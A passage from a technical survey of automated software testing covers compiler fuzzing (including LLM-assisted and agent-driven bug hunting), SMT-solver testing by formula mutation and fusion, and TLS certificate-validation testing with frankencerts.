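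In eleven months, developers confirmed 147 distinct bugs from this testing, 79 in GCC and 68 in LLVM. Of these, 95 were miscompilations, 33 were crashes, and 19 made compilation extremely slow or stopped it from finishing. None of the seed programs had exposed a bug before Orion deleted code from them. Orion found 46 miscompilations in GCC, slightly more than the 40 or so that Csmith had found there over several years, and did so after developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith could find.

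One of the seeds, a test from GCC's own test suite that every compiler handled correctly, led to an LLVM bug that the developer who fixed it called "very, very concerning". The test passed three-byte structs to a function that stopped the program if any value was wrong. No value was wrong, so the stops never ran, and Orion deleted some of them. This made the function short enough for LLVM to copy into its caller, where two optimisations conflicted. One combined the three bytes into a single four-byte read. The other treated that read as undefined because it went past the end of the struct, and left out the instructions that should have filled in the values.

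YARPGen found bugs after Csmith had stopped finding many. Livinskii and colleagues reported 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's C++ compiler. Testers still use both generators. Regehr (2026) cites a test in which a C compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

Csmith's approach also worked for compilers that generate code for graphics processors. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how an undergraduate, Christopher Lidbury, adapted Csmith to OpenCL, a language for such processors. The adapted version found more than 50 bugs, mostly in commercial compilers. A compiler for graphics processors is usually part of the driver on the user's machine, so programmers can't easily predict its bugs or work around them.

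### Language models as generators

Csmith took years to write, and writing a similar tool for another language means starting almost from scratch. Language models can already write code in many languages. In *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs*, Italiano and Cummins (2025) built a testing system around a language model in fewer than 150 lines of code.

One system starts with a function that does almost nothing and repeatedly asks a language model to complicate it, with instructions such as "add pointers code". After each change, it compares the size of the machine code from different compilers, versions or settings. In one run, five changes and a minute of computing produced a function for which GCC 15 generated 36% more machine code than GCC 14. The system found 24 confirmed bugs in compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift.

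Italiano and Cummins looked for cases where a compiler missed a chance to make a program smaller, rather than for miscompilations. They chose this goal because it tolerates more kinds of test program, and code from a language model isn't guaranteed to be valid. They still had to filter out programs with undefined behaviour.

The model was also slow. Ricardo, Santos Junior and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment alongside Csmith in *On the Practicality of LLM-Based Compiler Fuzzing*. In three hours, Csmith produced 2,063 programs on an ordinary processor, while the best of six language models produced 186 on an A100, an expensive graphics processor for AI work. About 5% of the compilable programs from each revealed a possible missed optimisation, so the model's programs were as useful as Csmith's. But because Csmith was faster, it found 96 such cases, nearly 20 times as many as the model.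 YARPGen was just as fast as Csmith but found only one. All six models were small, with at most 16 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

Invalid programs are a more serious problem when testing for miscompilations. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, examined Fuzz4All, an earlier tool that uses a language model to generate every test program. Its developers found that only 37% of its C programs were valid. Fuzz4All produced about 16,000 valid programs in 24 hours, while Csmith can produce about a million overnight. Fuzz4All's programs averaged 18 lines and had exposed no miscompilations in C compilers.

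Ni and Li therefore used a model only to prepare code. Their tool, LegoFuzz, took about a million functions from open-source projects and had GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, rewrite each one as a self-contained function that takes and returns numbers. The tool ran each rewritten function on random inputs, discarded any input that led to undefined behaviour, and recorded the values of the variables at each line. It kept 553,246 functions, and using the model cost $394.

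A conventional program then combines these functions without calling the model again. Suppose a variable `d` always holds 1 at a certain line, and another function, `func1`, returns 2 when called with 1 and 0. LegoFuzz can replace `d` with `func1(1, 0) - 1`. The value is still 1, but the compiler now has to analyse two functions together. By repeating this step, LegoFuzz can build programs of tens of thousands of lines, and making one takes 0.02 seconds on average. Like Csmith's programs, they print checksums for comparison across compilers and settings.

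Ni and Li reported 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, of which 30 were miscompilations and 8 were duplicates of other people's reports. One miscompilation came from GCC code written in 2006 or earlier, so testing with Csmith, Orion and YARPGen had not found it. When Ni and Li tested the same compilers with the individual functions, they found no bugs, so finding bugs depended on combining the functions as well as on the variety the model supplied.

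Other researchers have also moved the model out of the main testing loop. For *Mut4All* (2025), a model read old bug reports and wrote small programs that alter test code, at about 8 cents each. These led to 34 bug reports for GCC's and LLVM's C++ compilers, 17 of which developers had confirmed as new. In *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), Maltsis and Winterer have a model label each expression in existing programs with its type and the variables available there. A simple tool can then swap one expression for another of the same type. In one Go program, it replaced the length of a list with `8 * 8`, which crashed the standard Go compiler.

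The model sometimes makes mistakes while adding labels, such as changing a name or inserting an extra bracket. Because labelling should leave the program itself unchanged, the tool can compare the labelled copy with the original character by character and repair it. On average, 96% of the altered programs were valid. In six months of testing 27 compilers, solvers, databases and other programs, Maltsis and Winterer found 128 new bugs. The tool worked for 21 languages, which is its main advantage over Csmith.

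A model can also read the compiler's own source code and write tests for parts that existing tests miss. In *GapForge*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a GCC function that handles special characters, such as tabs, and runs only when the user selects an obscure option. Their model worked out both the option and the kind of program needed to reach the function. In 72 hours, their tool found 12 failures in GCC and LLVM, including four miscompilations. *Discovering 100+ Compiler Defects in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that another model-based tool found 106 bugs in the same two compilers, 76 of them confirmed.

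### An AI-written fuzzer for NVIDIA's compiler

In these projects, researchers designed the testing tool and used a model for part of the work. Justin Lebar, an engineer who had spent a decade on compilers for machine learning, had a model do nearly all of the work. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes the results.

In January 2026, Lebar and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a fuzzer for LLVM. A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software. This one generated random programs, passed each through part of the compiler, and checked that the program still did the same thing, usually by running both versions. After a few weeks, Lebar had found and fixed five bugs in the part of LLVM that combines instructions.

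In mid-May, Lebar tried the same technique on ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level compiler for its graphics processors, and expected it to go worse. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of ptxas, so Lebar couldn't run one optimisation at a time or fix a bug before continuing. A fuzzer tends to keep finding a bug until it is fixed, so the tester has to change the generator after each discovery to avoid it.

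This time the AI did that tedious work. It decided which instructions to test and which sequences of them were free of undefined behaviour. After each bug, it changed the fuzzer and shrank the failing program, often for an hour or more. Lebar never looked at the fuzzer's code and left it running overnight. In three days it had produced 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later about 80. Some probably share a root cause, so the number of distinct bugs is likely lower. Lebar attributed the difference from January mainly to a better model, ChatGPT 5.5 instead of 5.2.

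A similar fuzzer found bugs at about the same rate in the part of LLVM that generates code for AMD's graphics processors. By the time Lebar published, AMD had fixed five of them. Then both fuzzers began to take hours to find new bugs.

Lebar next asked Claude to read LLVM's source code and look for bugs, using 50 agents at a time. They reported one bug every four minutes in the AMD code and almost two a minute in the code for x86, the processor family in most PCs. The x86 rate was not falling when Lebar stopped them. The agents cost more than $10,000 in a few hours. A few days of fuzzing had cost about $1,000 at pay-per-use prices, and less on a subscription.

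The agents' reports were also less reliable. Every fuzzer failure came with a program that the compiler demonstrably got wrong, but the agents reported whatever they judged to be bugs and were sometimes mistaken. The bugs they found were less severe on average. Lebar had checked only about a fifth of the x86 reports, so the number of real bugs is unknown.

One of the 30 or so reports Lebar examined was very serious. An atomic store writes a value to memory in a single step, so no other part of the program can see it half-written. In some cases LLVM split such a store into two ordinary ones. Lebar estimated that the resulting program would work 99% of the time and corrupt data the other 1%. A fuzzer would probably have missed this, because the output would differ only when the timing was exactly wrong. If the budget allowed, Lebar would skip fuzzing next time and use only agents. In an update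 on 1 June, Lebar added that a newer Claude model filtered out minor bugs much better and might have cut the cost of finding each significant one to about a fifth, a rough estimate from early trials.

Comparison can also filter the agents' reports. In *Archer*, Ni and Li (2026) had agents review proposed changes to LLVM's optimiser, but allowed them to report a bug only with a program that demonstrated it. Their system first tries to prove that the program means the same before and after optimisation. If the proof attempt is inconclusive, it runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. The discrepancy must also occur only with the proposed change, which rules out older bugs.

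Archer reviewed 398 changes from two months of LLVM's development, for an average of $2.50 each. It found bugs in 51 of them, including 34 miscompilations. Review had already ended for 36 of those 51 changes. When Ni and Li published, LLVM's developers had fixed 33 of the bugs, confirmed another 11 and declined to act on three, which Ni and Li count as a false-report rate of 6%. The other four reports were still unconfirmed.

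## How SMT solvers were tested with mutated and combined formulas

SMT solvers are easier to compare than compilers because a solver's main output is a single word, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". The comparison needs no checksum, and the generator doesn't have to avoid undefined behaviour, because every well-formed formula in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers, is either satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

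Two correct solvers can return different values for the same formula. For "x is greater than 3", one may return 4 and the other 5. Testers therefore compare only the answers "sat" (satisfiable) and "unsat" (unsatisfiable), not the values. A solver may also return "unknown" or run out of time, which doesn't contradict either answer.

### Why a wrong "unsatisfiable" is dangerous

Suppose a program accepts a whole number n from 1 to 10 and divides by n − 7. A program verifier, which tries to prove that software has no errors of a certain kind, could give a solver this formula:

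```
n >= 1  and  n <= 10  and  n - 7 = 0
```

The correct answer is "satisfiable", because n can be 7. Given that answer, the verifier warns about a division by zero. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" instead, the verifier reports that the program is safe, and the program crashes when someone enters 7.

*Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) calls only this kind of error critical. It also affects tools that use a solver to find test inputs, because they never try an input that the solver has wrongly ruled out. Companies rely on these answers at a large scale. *Fuzzing SMT Solvers via Two-Dimensional Input Space Exploration* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites a report that Amazon made tens of millions of solver calls a day to keep one of its services secure.

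A wrong "satisfiable" is easier to catch, because a tester can put the solver's proposed values, called a model, back into the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every model fails this check. The check also catches wrong values for a formula that is satisfiable, an error called an invalid model. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, give an example from CVC4, a widely used academic solver. For a formula requiring two numbers whose product is 1, CVC4 returned −3/2 and −1/2, whose product is 3/4.

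To check an "unsatisfiable" result, a tester needs a second solver, a proof that another program can verify, or a formula whose answer is already known. The testing campaigns described here mostly used second solvers and formulas with known answers.

### Swapping one operator for another

Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere began this line of work in 2009 with FuzzSMT. The tool used a grammar to generate random formulas about arrays and bit vectors, which are fixed-length rows of bits like the integers in a processor. Nobody knew the right answers to these formulas, so the tool could detect a wrong answer only when solvers disagreed. Winterer and colleagues count 16 defects that it found in five solvers.

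Over the next decade, solvers became much more reliable. Users reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3, Microsoft's solver, between April 2015 and October 2019, and fewer than 50 in CVC4 in more than nine years. Nearly all of these bugs were found when another program that relied on the solver went wrong, rather than through automated testing.

Winterer and colleagues then tried a very simple method. Their tool, OpFuzz, takes an existing formula and replaces one operator with another that accepts and returns the same types of value. In this example, `a` is a real number:

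```
seed:         (2 * a) / a  >  a * a  >  1
first swap:   (2 * a) / a  =  a * a  =  1
second swap:  (2 * a) / a  =  a / a  =  1
```

The last formula is satisfiable, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable". If `a` is not 0, the formula is false, because the left side is 2 and can't equal 1. If `a` is 0, both fractions become 0/0. SMT-LIB lets a division by zero have any value, as long as the same division has the same value everywhere in the formula, so 0/0 can be 1, which makes the formula true.

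The types matter because a solver rejects a badly formed formula before trying to solve it. OpFuzz can replace `>` with `=` because both compare numbers and return true or false. It can't replace that `>` with `*`, because the formula as a whole must be true or false and a product is a number. By the same rule, it can swap "and" with "or", and "for all" with "there exists".

A swap can change the correct answer. The seed above is satisfiable, for example with `a` = 1.2, but the first swap makes it unsatisfiable and the second makes it satisfiable again. OpFuzz therefore needs a second solver for comparison, unlike Orion, whose deletions in C programs leave the correct output unchanged. OpFuzz runs each new formula through Z3 and CVC4, compares their answers, and then makes another swap. It typically repeats this 200 to 400 times per seed.

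OpFuzz consisted of 212 lines of Python. Between September 2019 and September 2020, developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs that it found, 578 in Z3 and 241 in CVC4. Only 184 were soundness bugs, which OpFuzz detected by comparing the solvers' answers. Another 501 were crashes, and 102 were invalid models, which the solvers' own checks detected. A tester with the same generated formulas and only one solver could therefore have found most of the bugs.

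OpFuzz can change the operators in a formula but not its shape. In 2021 the same group and Jiwon Park presented a successor, TypeFuzz, that can change both. It replaces an expression in the seed with a new one of the same type, built from an operator and other parts of the seed. For example, it could replace the 1 in `x + 1 > 0` with `x * x`, which OpFuzz could not do because it cannot add operators. Like OpFuzz, TypeFuzz relies on comparing solvers.

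### Comparing one solver at different settings

A tester can also run one solver with different options and compare the answers, much as compiler testers compare optimisation levels. Yao and colleagues counted 574 options in Z3 and 457 in CVC4. Many of these set which algorithm the solver uses for a given task, so changing them should not change the answer.

There are too many combinations of options to try, and most make no difference to a given formula. For example, an option for searching text has no effect on a formula about integers. The group's tool, Falcon, first finds which options matter for which operations. It generates formulas that contain only a few kinds of operation, changes one option at a time, and records whether the change affected the answer, the solving time or the parts of the solver's code that ran. When it tests a new formula, it varies only the options that matter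 for the operations in that formula, and favours settings that run more of the code.

Between March and August 2020, Falcon found 518 confirmed bugs in the two solvers. More than 90% of them required at least one non-default option, and 240 required three or more. By contrast, 489 of OpFuzz's 819 bugs appeared with the default settings, which most people use. Falcon reached parts of the solvers that other tools rarely tested, but many of its bugs probably affect fewer users.

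### When comparing solvers is not enough

Comparing solvers cannot reveal a bug when they all give the same wrong answer. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, found an unsatisfiable formula about strings that both Z3 and CVC4 reported as satisfiable. CVC4 mishandled the conversion of strings to numbers because its developers had overlooked the empty string. Checking the returned models might have exposed this error, but it could not have exposed a wrong "unsatisfiable" from both solvers, because that answer comes with no model.

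A tester also can't compare solvers on a feature that only one of them supports. In *DIVER*, Kim, So and Oh found a soundness bug in cvc5, the successor to CVC4, using a formula with a function that overwrites part of a string. No other solver had that function.

In both situations the tester needs to know the right answer in advance. Researchers have found several ways to build complicated formulas whose answers are known.

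### Building formulas around chosen values

The simplest way is to choose the values first. Mansur and colleagues' tool, STORM, breaks an existing formula into pieces, works out which are true for a given set of values, and builds new formulas that are true for the same values.

Suppose the seed contains the conditions "x > 5 or y = 2" and "x + y < 10", and the chosen values are x = 3 and y = 4. Then "x > 5" and "y = 2" are false, and "x + y < 10" is true because the sum is 7. STORM combines the pieces at random with "and" and "not", and keeps track of whether each result is true. For example, "x + y < 10 and x > 5" is false because its second half is false. When STORM puts a piece into the new formula, it uses a true piece as it is and negates a false one:

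```
not (x + y < 10  and  x > 5)
not (y = 2)
```

Both lines are true when x is 3 and y is 4, so the new formula is satisfiable, and a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" is wrong. The values don't have to satisfy the seed, so STORM can also use unsatisfiable seeds.

STORM changes only how the pieces fit together, but this was enough to expose serious bugs. One of them involved these three conditions, in which A and B can each be true or false:

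```
not B
not ((not A) and B)
A
```

They are all true if A is true and B is false, but one of Z3's optional simplification procedures made it return "unsatisfiable". When Mansur and colleagues gave Z3 the equivalent formula "(not B) and A", the bug did not appear.

The group tested seven solvers with STORM and found 29 critical bugs in three of them. Developers confirmed all 29 and had fixed 19 by the time of publication. The formulas were realistic enough that one Z3 developer thought a tool from their own doctoral thesis had produced one. Because every STORM formula is satisfiable, the method can't reveal a solver that wrongly returns "satisfiable".

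Kim and colleagues wanted to change formulas more freely. Their tool, Diver, starts with a satisfiable seed and a model for it, replaces part of the seed with a random expression, and keeps the result only if the model still makes it true. One of their examples is this formula:

```
0 <= y  and  x = 2 + y
```

The original formula is true when x is 3 and y is 1. Diver might replace the first `y` with `(y - 1) / x`. For the same values, this expression is 0, and `0 <= 0` is true, so the new formula is satisfiable too.

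Most random replacements fail this test, so Diver first estimates where they are likely to succeed. The first `y` can be replaced by any expression whose value is at least 0, but the second only by one whose value is 1, so Diver chooses the first about a thousand times as often.

Diver found 25 new bugs, 12 of them soundness bugs, in solver versions from 2021 and 2022, after the earlier campaigns had led to hundreds of fixes. Kim and colleagues then ran five older tools, including STORM, OpFuzz and TypeFuzz, on each of the same seeds 30 times for an hour. Together the five tools found seven of the 25 bugs. The comparison favoured Diver because it had already found bugs from those seeds. But seven of the 25 bugs required functions that only one solver supports, so tools that compare different solvers could not have found them.

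### Combining two formulas into one

Semantic fusion, the method that exposed the shared error in Z3 and CVC4, combines two formulas that have the same known answer. These two are both satisfiable, for example with x = 2 and y = −1:

```
x > 0  and  x > 1
y < 0  and  y < 1
```

A tester could simply join them with "and", but they share no variables, so a solver could handle each half separately. Semantic fusion ties the halves together with a new variable, z, which stands for some function of x and y. If z = x + y, then x = z − y and y = z − x. Winterer and colleagues call the sum a fusion function and the two rearranged forms inversion functions. Their tool, YinYang, joins the formulas and replaces some occurrences of x and y, chosen at random, with these forms:

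```
(x > 0  and  z - y > 1)  and  (z - x < 0  and  y < 1)
```

With x = 2 and y = −1, z is 1, so z − y is 2, which is greater than 1, and z − x is −1, which is less than 0. The other two conditions haven't changed, so the fused formula is satisfiable. The formula doesn't need to state that z equals x + y, because one set of values that works is enough to make it satisfiable.

Unsatisfiable formulas need more care, because no set of values may work. Both of these are impossible:

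```
x > 0  and  x < 0
y != y
```

YinYang joins unsatisfiable formulas with "or", which probably makes the solver's task harder because it has to rule out both halves. After some replacements, the result might be:

```
(x > 0  and  z - y < 0)  or  (z - x != y)
```

This formula is satisfiable. If x is 1, y is 5 and z is 2, then z − y is −3, and the first half is true. The replacements were valid only for z = x + y, and nothing in the formula requires that. YinYang therefore adds the missing condition:

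```
((x > 0  and  z - y < 0)  or  (z - x != y))  and  z = x + y
```

Now z − y must equal x and z − x must equal y, so both halves are still unsatisfiable. In general, the fused formula for the unsatisfiable case is "(first formula or second formula) and z = f(x, y)", where f is the fusion function.

In an example with z = x · y, Winterer and colleagues also add x = z / y and y = z / x. The equation z = x · y would not be enough alone, because if y is 0, z / y is a division by zero, which can have any value and so might not equal x.

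The method also works for text. If x is "foo" and y is "bar", z can be "foobar". The first three characters of z are x, and deleting "foo" from z leaves y.

The expected answer for a fused formula is reliable only if its seed formulas were labeled correctly. Winterer and colleagues used Z3 to label about 75,000 existing formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable and checked the labels with CVC4. If both solvers were wrong about a seed, the expected answer could also be wrong. Such errors were unlikely because most of the seeds came from a standard collection that many people had already run through several solvers.

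YinYang generated about 800 million formulas over four months in 2019. Developers confirmed 45 bugs, 29 of them soundness bugs, a much higher share than OpFuzz later found. Fusing the variables was essential to finding most of the bugs. When Winterer and colleagues took the seeds behind 50 of their reported bugs and joined them with "and" or "or" without fusing variables, only five of the bugs reappeared.

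### Using a language model to write the generator

Solvers keep gaining new features, and someone has to update the testing tools to cover them. Language models can read the documentation, but earlier attempts to have them write formulas directly were slow, and about half of the formulas were invalid. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead had a model write formula generators, which then ran without the model.

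For each theory, such as integers or strings, GPT-4 read the documentation, summarised the grammar and wrote a Python program that generates random expressions. Once4All ran each program 20 times and passed the expressions to the solvers. If the solvers reported errors, GPT-4 used the error messages to correct the program, for up to ten rounds. In difficult theories, often fewer than 30% of the expressions were valid at first, and more than 80% were valid after the corrections. Generators written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as GPT-4's.

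Once4All then puts the expressions into the skeletons of existing formulas. This idea comes from an earlier tool, HistFuzz, which built new tests from the skeletons of formulas that had exposed bugs in the past. In one example, Once4All starts with the formula "T = 0 or T < 1". It removes both conditions but keeps the "or", and fills the gaps with one expression about integers and one about strings:

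```
seed:      T = 0  or  T < 1
skeleton:  ____  or  ____
result:    (T mod 3) is divisible by 3  or  s = ""
```

Sun and colleagues adapted this example from a formula that crashed cvc5. Skeletons matter because parts of a formula that don't affect its meaning can still affect the solver. One cvc5 bug appeared only if the formula began with "there exists an integer f", although f occurred nowhere else.

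Once4All compares Z3 with cvc5, or two versions of one solver if the other solver lacks a feature. When the answers differ, it substitutes the values from the "satisfiable" solver's model into the formula. If the formula evaluates to true, the other solver is wrong. If it evaluates to false, the model is invalid, but the formula may still be satisfiable with other values.

Thirty-five of the 45 bugs that Sun and colleagues reported were crashes, and only four were soundness bugs. Eleven of the 45 involved new theories or theories specific to one solver, which the older tools could not test. In a separate 24-hour experiment on recent releases, six older tools, including HistFuzz, OpFuzz and YinYang, each found at most three known bugs.

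### What the bug counts include

The campaigns counted different things, so their totals aren't directly comparable:

| Tool | Testing period | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang | July–October 2019 | 57 | 45 | 41 | 29 soundness bugs |
| OpFuzz | September 2019–September 2020 | 1,092 | 819 | 685 | 184 soundness bugs |
| STORM | published 2020 | not stated | 29 | 19 | 29, all wrong "unsatisfiable" |
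| Falcon | March–August 2020 | 698 | 518 | 469 | 104, including invalid models |
| Diver | 2022 | 29 | 21 | 14 | 12 soundness bugs, not all confirmed |
| Once4All | published 2025 | 45 | 43 | 40 | 4 soundness bugs |

STORM's total is low partly because Mansur and colleagues left out crashes and other less serious bugs. Falcon's total is high partly because the tool tested many unusual settings. The later tools also had fewer old bugs left to find.

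The Yin-Yang project at ETH Zurich, which includes OpFuzz, TypeFuzz and related tools, has the largest bug totals. By 29 September 2022, it listed 1,199 bugs in Z3 and 465 in CVC4 and cvc5, and developers had fixed 1,243 of them. The list included 463 soundness bugs. The project doesn't state whether these totals include unconfirmed reports.

### Why small changes exposed so many bugs

Users had good reason to trust Z3 and CVC4. Both solvers had large test suites and regularly did well in an annual competition that heavily penalises wrong answers. But the competition draws on the same public collection of formulas that supplied most of OpFuzz's seeds, and Winterer and colleagues found that the unmodified seeds hardly ever exposed a bug. The developers had probably already fixed the errors these formulas could reveal, while nobody had systematically tried slightly different ones.

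Winterer and colleagues measured how much additional code the new formulas ran by making 300 successive changes to each of 1,000 seeds. The seeds alone ran 33.2% of the lines in Z3, and adding the changed formulas raised this to only 33.5%. In CVC4, the share rose from 28.5% to 28.8%. Most of the bugs were therefore probably in code that existing tests already ran, but were triggered by values or combinations that those tests did not include.

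Logs of the solvers' internal steps support this. With each further swap, the steps differed more from those for the original seed, even though the solver ran mostly the same code. Winterer and colleagues regard this as only a partial explanation.

The fixes suggest the same. Many changed ten lines or fewer, and most of these handled a special case the developers had missed. One Z3 bug involved "distinct", an operator that requires all its operands to differ. In some formulas, Z3 skipped the last operand. The developer fixed the bug by deleting two characters.

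Another Z3 bug involved XNOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they are equal. For two bits, XNOR is the opposite of XOR, which gives 1 if they differ. Z3 wrongly computed XNOR of three bits the same way, by taking the opposite of their XOR. If all three bits are 1, XNOR of the first two is 1, and XNOR of that result and the third is also 1. Applying XOR in the same order gives 0 and then 1, so Z3's answer was 0. A test with only two operands would never have revealed the error.

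Many of the faults were in rewriting rules, which simplify a formula before the solver works on it. Like a compiler's optimisations, each rule is correct only under certain conditions. For example, CVC4 replaced the square root of x with "a number y such that y · y = x". No real number y satisfies this if x is negative, so CVC4 returned "unsatisfiable" for a formula that required a negative x. But SMT-LIB lets the square root of a negative number have any value, so the formula was satisfiable.

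The bugs were also concentrated in string formulas and nonlinear arithmetic, where formulas multiply variables together. Of the 157 soundness bugs that OpFuzz found in Z3, 56 were in the two main categories of string formulas and about 50 were in nonlinear arithmetic. One of the string categories accounted for 42 bugs but made up less than 1% of the seeds, so extra testing can't explain its share. Support for strings was relatively new, and earlier researchers had already singled it out as less mature.

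Simple formulas were enough to trigger most of the bugs. After Winterer and colleagues removed the irrelevant parts, 90% of the formulas that exposed bugs were shorter than 600 characters. A few random swaps in a short formula can easily produce a rare combination of operators, and a computer can try millions of such swaps.

New bugs also keep appearing as developers change the solvers. Most of the bugs Sun and colleagues found were only in the current development versions, although three had been in Z3 for more than six years. One developer thanked them for reporting "a new bug that I introduced in my last patch".

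## How TLS certificate checking was tested with synthetic certificates

A TLS library, like an SMT solver, gives one of two main answers: it accepts a certificate or rejects it. These answers are easy to compare, but testers need unusual certificates to make libraries disagree. Websites mostly present certificates that are valid or have common faults, such as an expired date. An attacker can build much stranger ones, which a library must also reject.

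### The checks a client must make

In 2014 Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, gave an example of a chain of three certificates. A root authority has certified a company's own authority, which has certified the company's web server:

| | Root CA | Enterprise CA | www.enterprise.com |
|---|---|---|---|
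| Issuer | Root CA | Root CA | Enterprise CA |
| Authority flag | yes | yes | no |
| Path length | no limit | 0 | – |
| Key usage | sign certificates | sign certificates | encrypt keys |
| Permitted names | any | `*.enterprise.com` | – |

The client starts with the web server's certificate and works up to a root on its list of trusted authorities, checking each certificate's validity dates. Each certificate's issuer must match the name in the certificate above it, and its signature must verify with that certificate's public key.

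Root CA and Enterprise CA must both have the authority flag. If a client didn't check it, the owner of www.enterprise.com could act as an authority and sign certificates for other people's websites. The path length limits how many authorities can follow in the chain. Enterprise CA has a path length of 0, so it can certify web servers but can't create another authority. It can certify only names that end in enterprise.com, so the client must reject a google.com certificate signed by Enterprise CA. The key usage restricts what each key can be used for, so a company's key for signing software shouldn't work for a web server. The final check is that the certificate's name matches the website, and some libraries leave this to the application.

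Certificates hold the authority flag, path length, key usage and permitted names in optional fields called extensions. An issuer can mark an extension as critical, and a client that doesn't recognise a critical extension must reject the certificate. Version 1 certificates, the oldest kind, have no extensions and therefore no authority flag. If a version 1 certificate appears in the chain where an authority's certificate should be, the client must either confirm by other means that it belongs to an authority or reject it.

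### Why the tests need invalid certificates

Testers can use invalid certificates to compare TLS libraries, because the correct response to an invalid certificate is to reject it. Csmith's developers worked hard to avoid generating invalid programs, since C defines no correct output for them.

Testers also need invalid certificates because the most dangerous bug is a missing check. A library that doesn't check dates still handles every valid certificate correctly, so only a certificate that has expired or is not yet valid can expose the error.

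A good test certificate is readable but breaks a rule that the library should check after reading it. Random bytes are useless as tests because a library can't read them as a certificate, so it never reaches its other checks. Writing good test certificates by hand is slow. MatrixSSL, a library for small devices, came with nine test certificates, OpenSSL with 44, and Mozilla's library NSS with 64. These certificates differed in only a few fields, such as key size. The test certificates for another library, GnuTLS, were all version 3, so they couldn't expose errors in handling version 1.

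### Recombining parts of real certificates

Brubaker and colleagues built new certificates, which they called frankencerts, out of pieces of real ones. They first collected 243,246 different certificates by scanning the internet for computers that accepted encrypted web connections. Almost a quarter had already expired, and 437 had version number 4, which doesn't exist. The researchers suspected a bug in the software that issued those 437, because the version field counts from zero, so software that writes 3 for version 3 is actually specifying version 4.

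Their program then split the certificates into parts. For most fields of a new certificate, it copied the value from a real certificate, chosen at random for each field. It also added up to ten extensions. For each, it randomly chose a type and then one of the different values that real certificates had for that type, so rare values were as likely as common ones. The key usage extension, for example, appeared in 132,970 real certificates but had only 54 different values, each equally likely to be chosen. The program also flipped an extension's critical mark 5% of the time.

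A few parts of each certificate couldn't be random. Every library rejects a chain if a certificate's issuer doesn't match the name in the certificate above it, so the program filled in the right issuer. It also gave each certificate a new key, which it needed for signing the next certificate in the chain. Every chain led to one of two test authorities that the researchers had added to each library's trusted list. The signatures were therefore correct, and any rejection must have had another cause.

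The program also made some synthetic parts by replacing extension values with random data in the right format, sometimes with a zero byte in the middle. Programs written in C often treat a zero byte as the end of a string, so they may read only the first part of such a value.

The researchers gave 8,127,600 frankencerts to eight libraries. They recorded each answer as 0 for "accept" or as an error number, and grouped the certificates by the pattern of answers. With three libraries, for example, a certificate that the first accepted and the others rejected with errors 34 and 1 would go into group 0-34-1. They found 208 discrepancies and traced them to 15 root causes by reading the libraries' source code. They had planned to include a ninth library, cryptlib, but found that it didn't check certificate chains at all because, according to a comment in its code, most users outside web browsing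 don't use commercial certificate authorities.

These were some of the flaws:

| Fault in the certificate or chain | Libraries that accepted it |
|---|---|
| Version 1 certificate used as an intermediate authority | GnuTLS, MatrixSSL |
| Too many authorities for the path length | MatrixSSL |
| Authority not allowed to certify this website | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| Authority's key not meant for signing certificates | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
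| Unknown critical extension | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| Server's certificate not meant for identifying servers | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| Certificate not yet valid | PolarSSL |

OpenSSL, NSS and the two Java libraries, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle, rejected certificates with any of the seven faults. Only the last two faults occurred in the real certificates from the scan, so testing with those certificates alone would have missed the other five.

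### How an attacker could use the flaws

Suppose an attacker owns shop.example and has an ordinary version 1 certificate for it from a trusted authority. The attacker uses the key for shop.example to sign a new certificate for bank.example, then intercepts a customer's connection to the bank, for instance by running the Wi-Fi in a café. The customer's software receives a chain from the trusted root to shop.example to bank.example. All the signatures are valid and the last certificate is for the right site, so the only fault is that shop.example isn't an authority.

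MatrixSSL's check for this amounted to:

```c
if (version_field > 1 && !authority_flag)
    reject();
```

Because the version field counts from zero, the condition can be true only for version 3 certificates. MatrixSSL skipped the check for version 1 and accepted the chain, so an application that relied on MatrixSSL could have sent the customer's password to the attacker. The attack was realistic because the scan had found thousands of version 1 certificates that certificate authorities had issued.

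GnuTLS had a subtler form of the same flaw. Its developers meant to allow version 1 certificates only for roots on the client's own list, so the code turned off the "allow version 1" setting before checking the rest of the chain. But the function that checked the chain used a different setting, "forbid version 1", which was also off, so it still accepted version 1 certificates. If an application trusted a version 1 root, the owner of any website certified by that root could act as an authority. The developers fixed the bug and issued a security warning.

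Another flaw was that some software correctly rejected a certificate but didn't report everything wrong with it. Brubaker and colleagues made certificates with every combination of three faults (an expired date, an untrusted issuer and a wrong name) and compared the reasons that libraries and browsers gave for rejecting them. If a certificate had expired, NSS reported only that, whatever else was wrong. Safari and Chrome on Linux also showed only the expiry warning for an expired certificate from an untrusted issuer.

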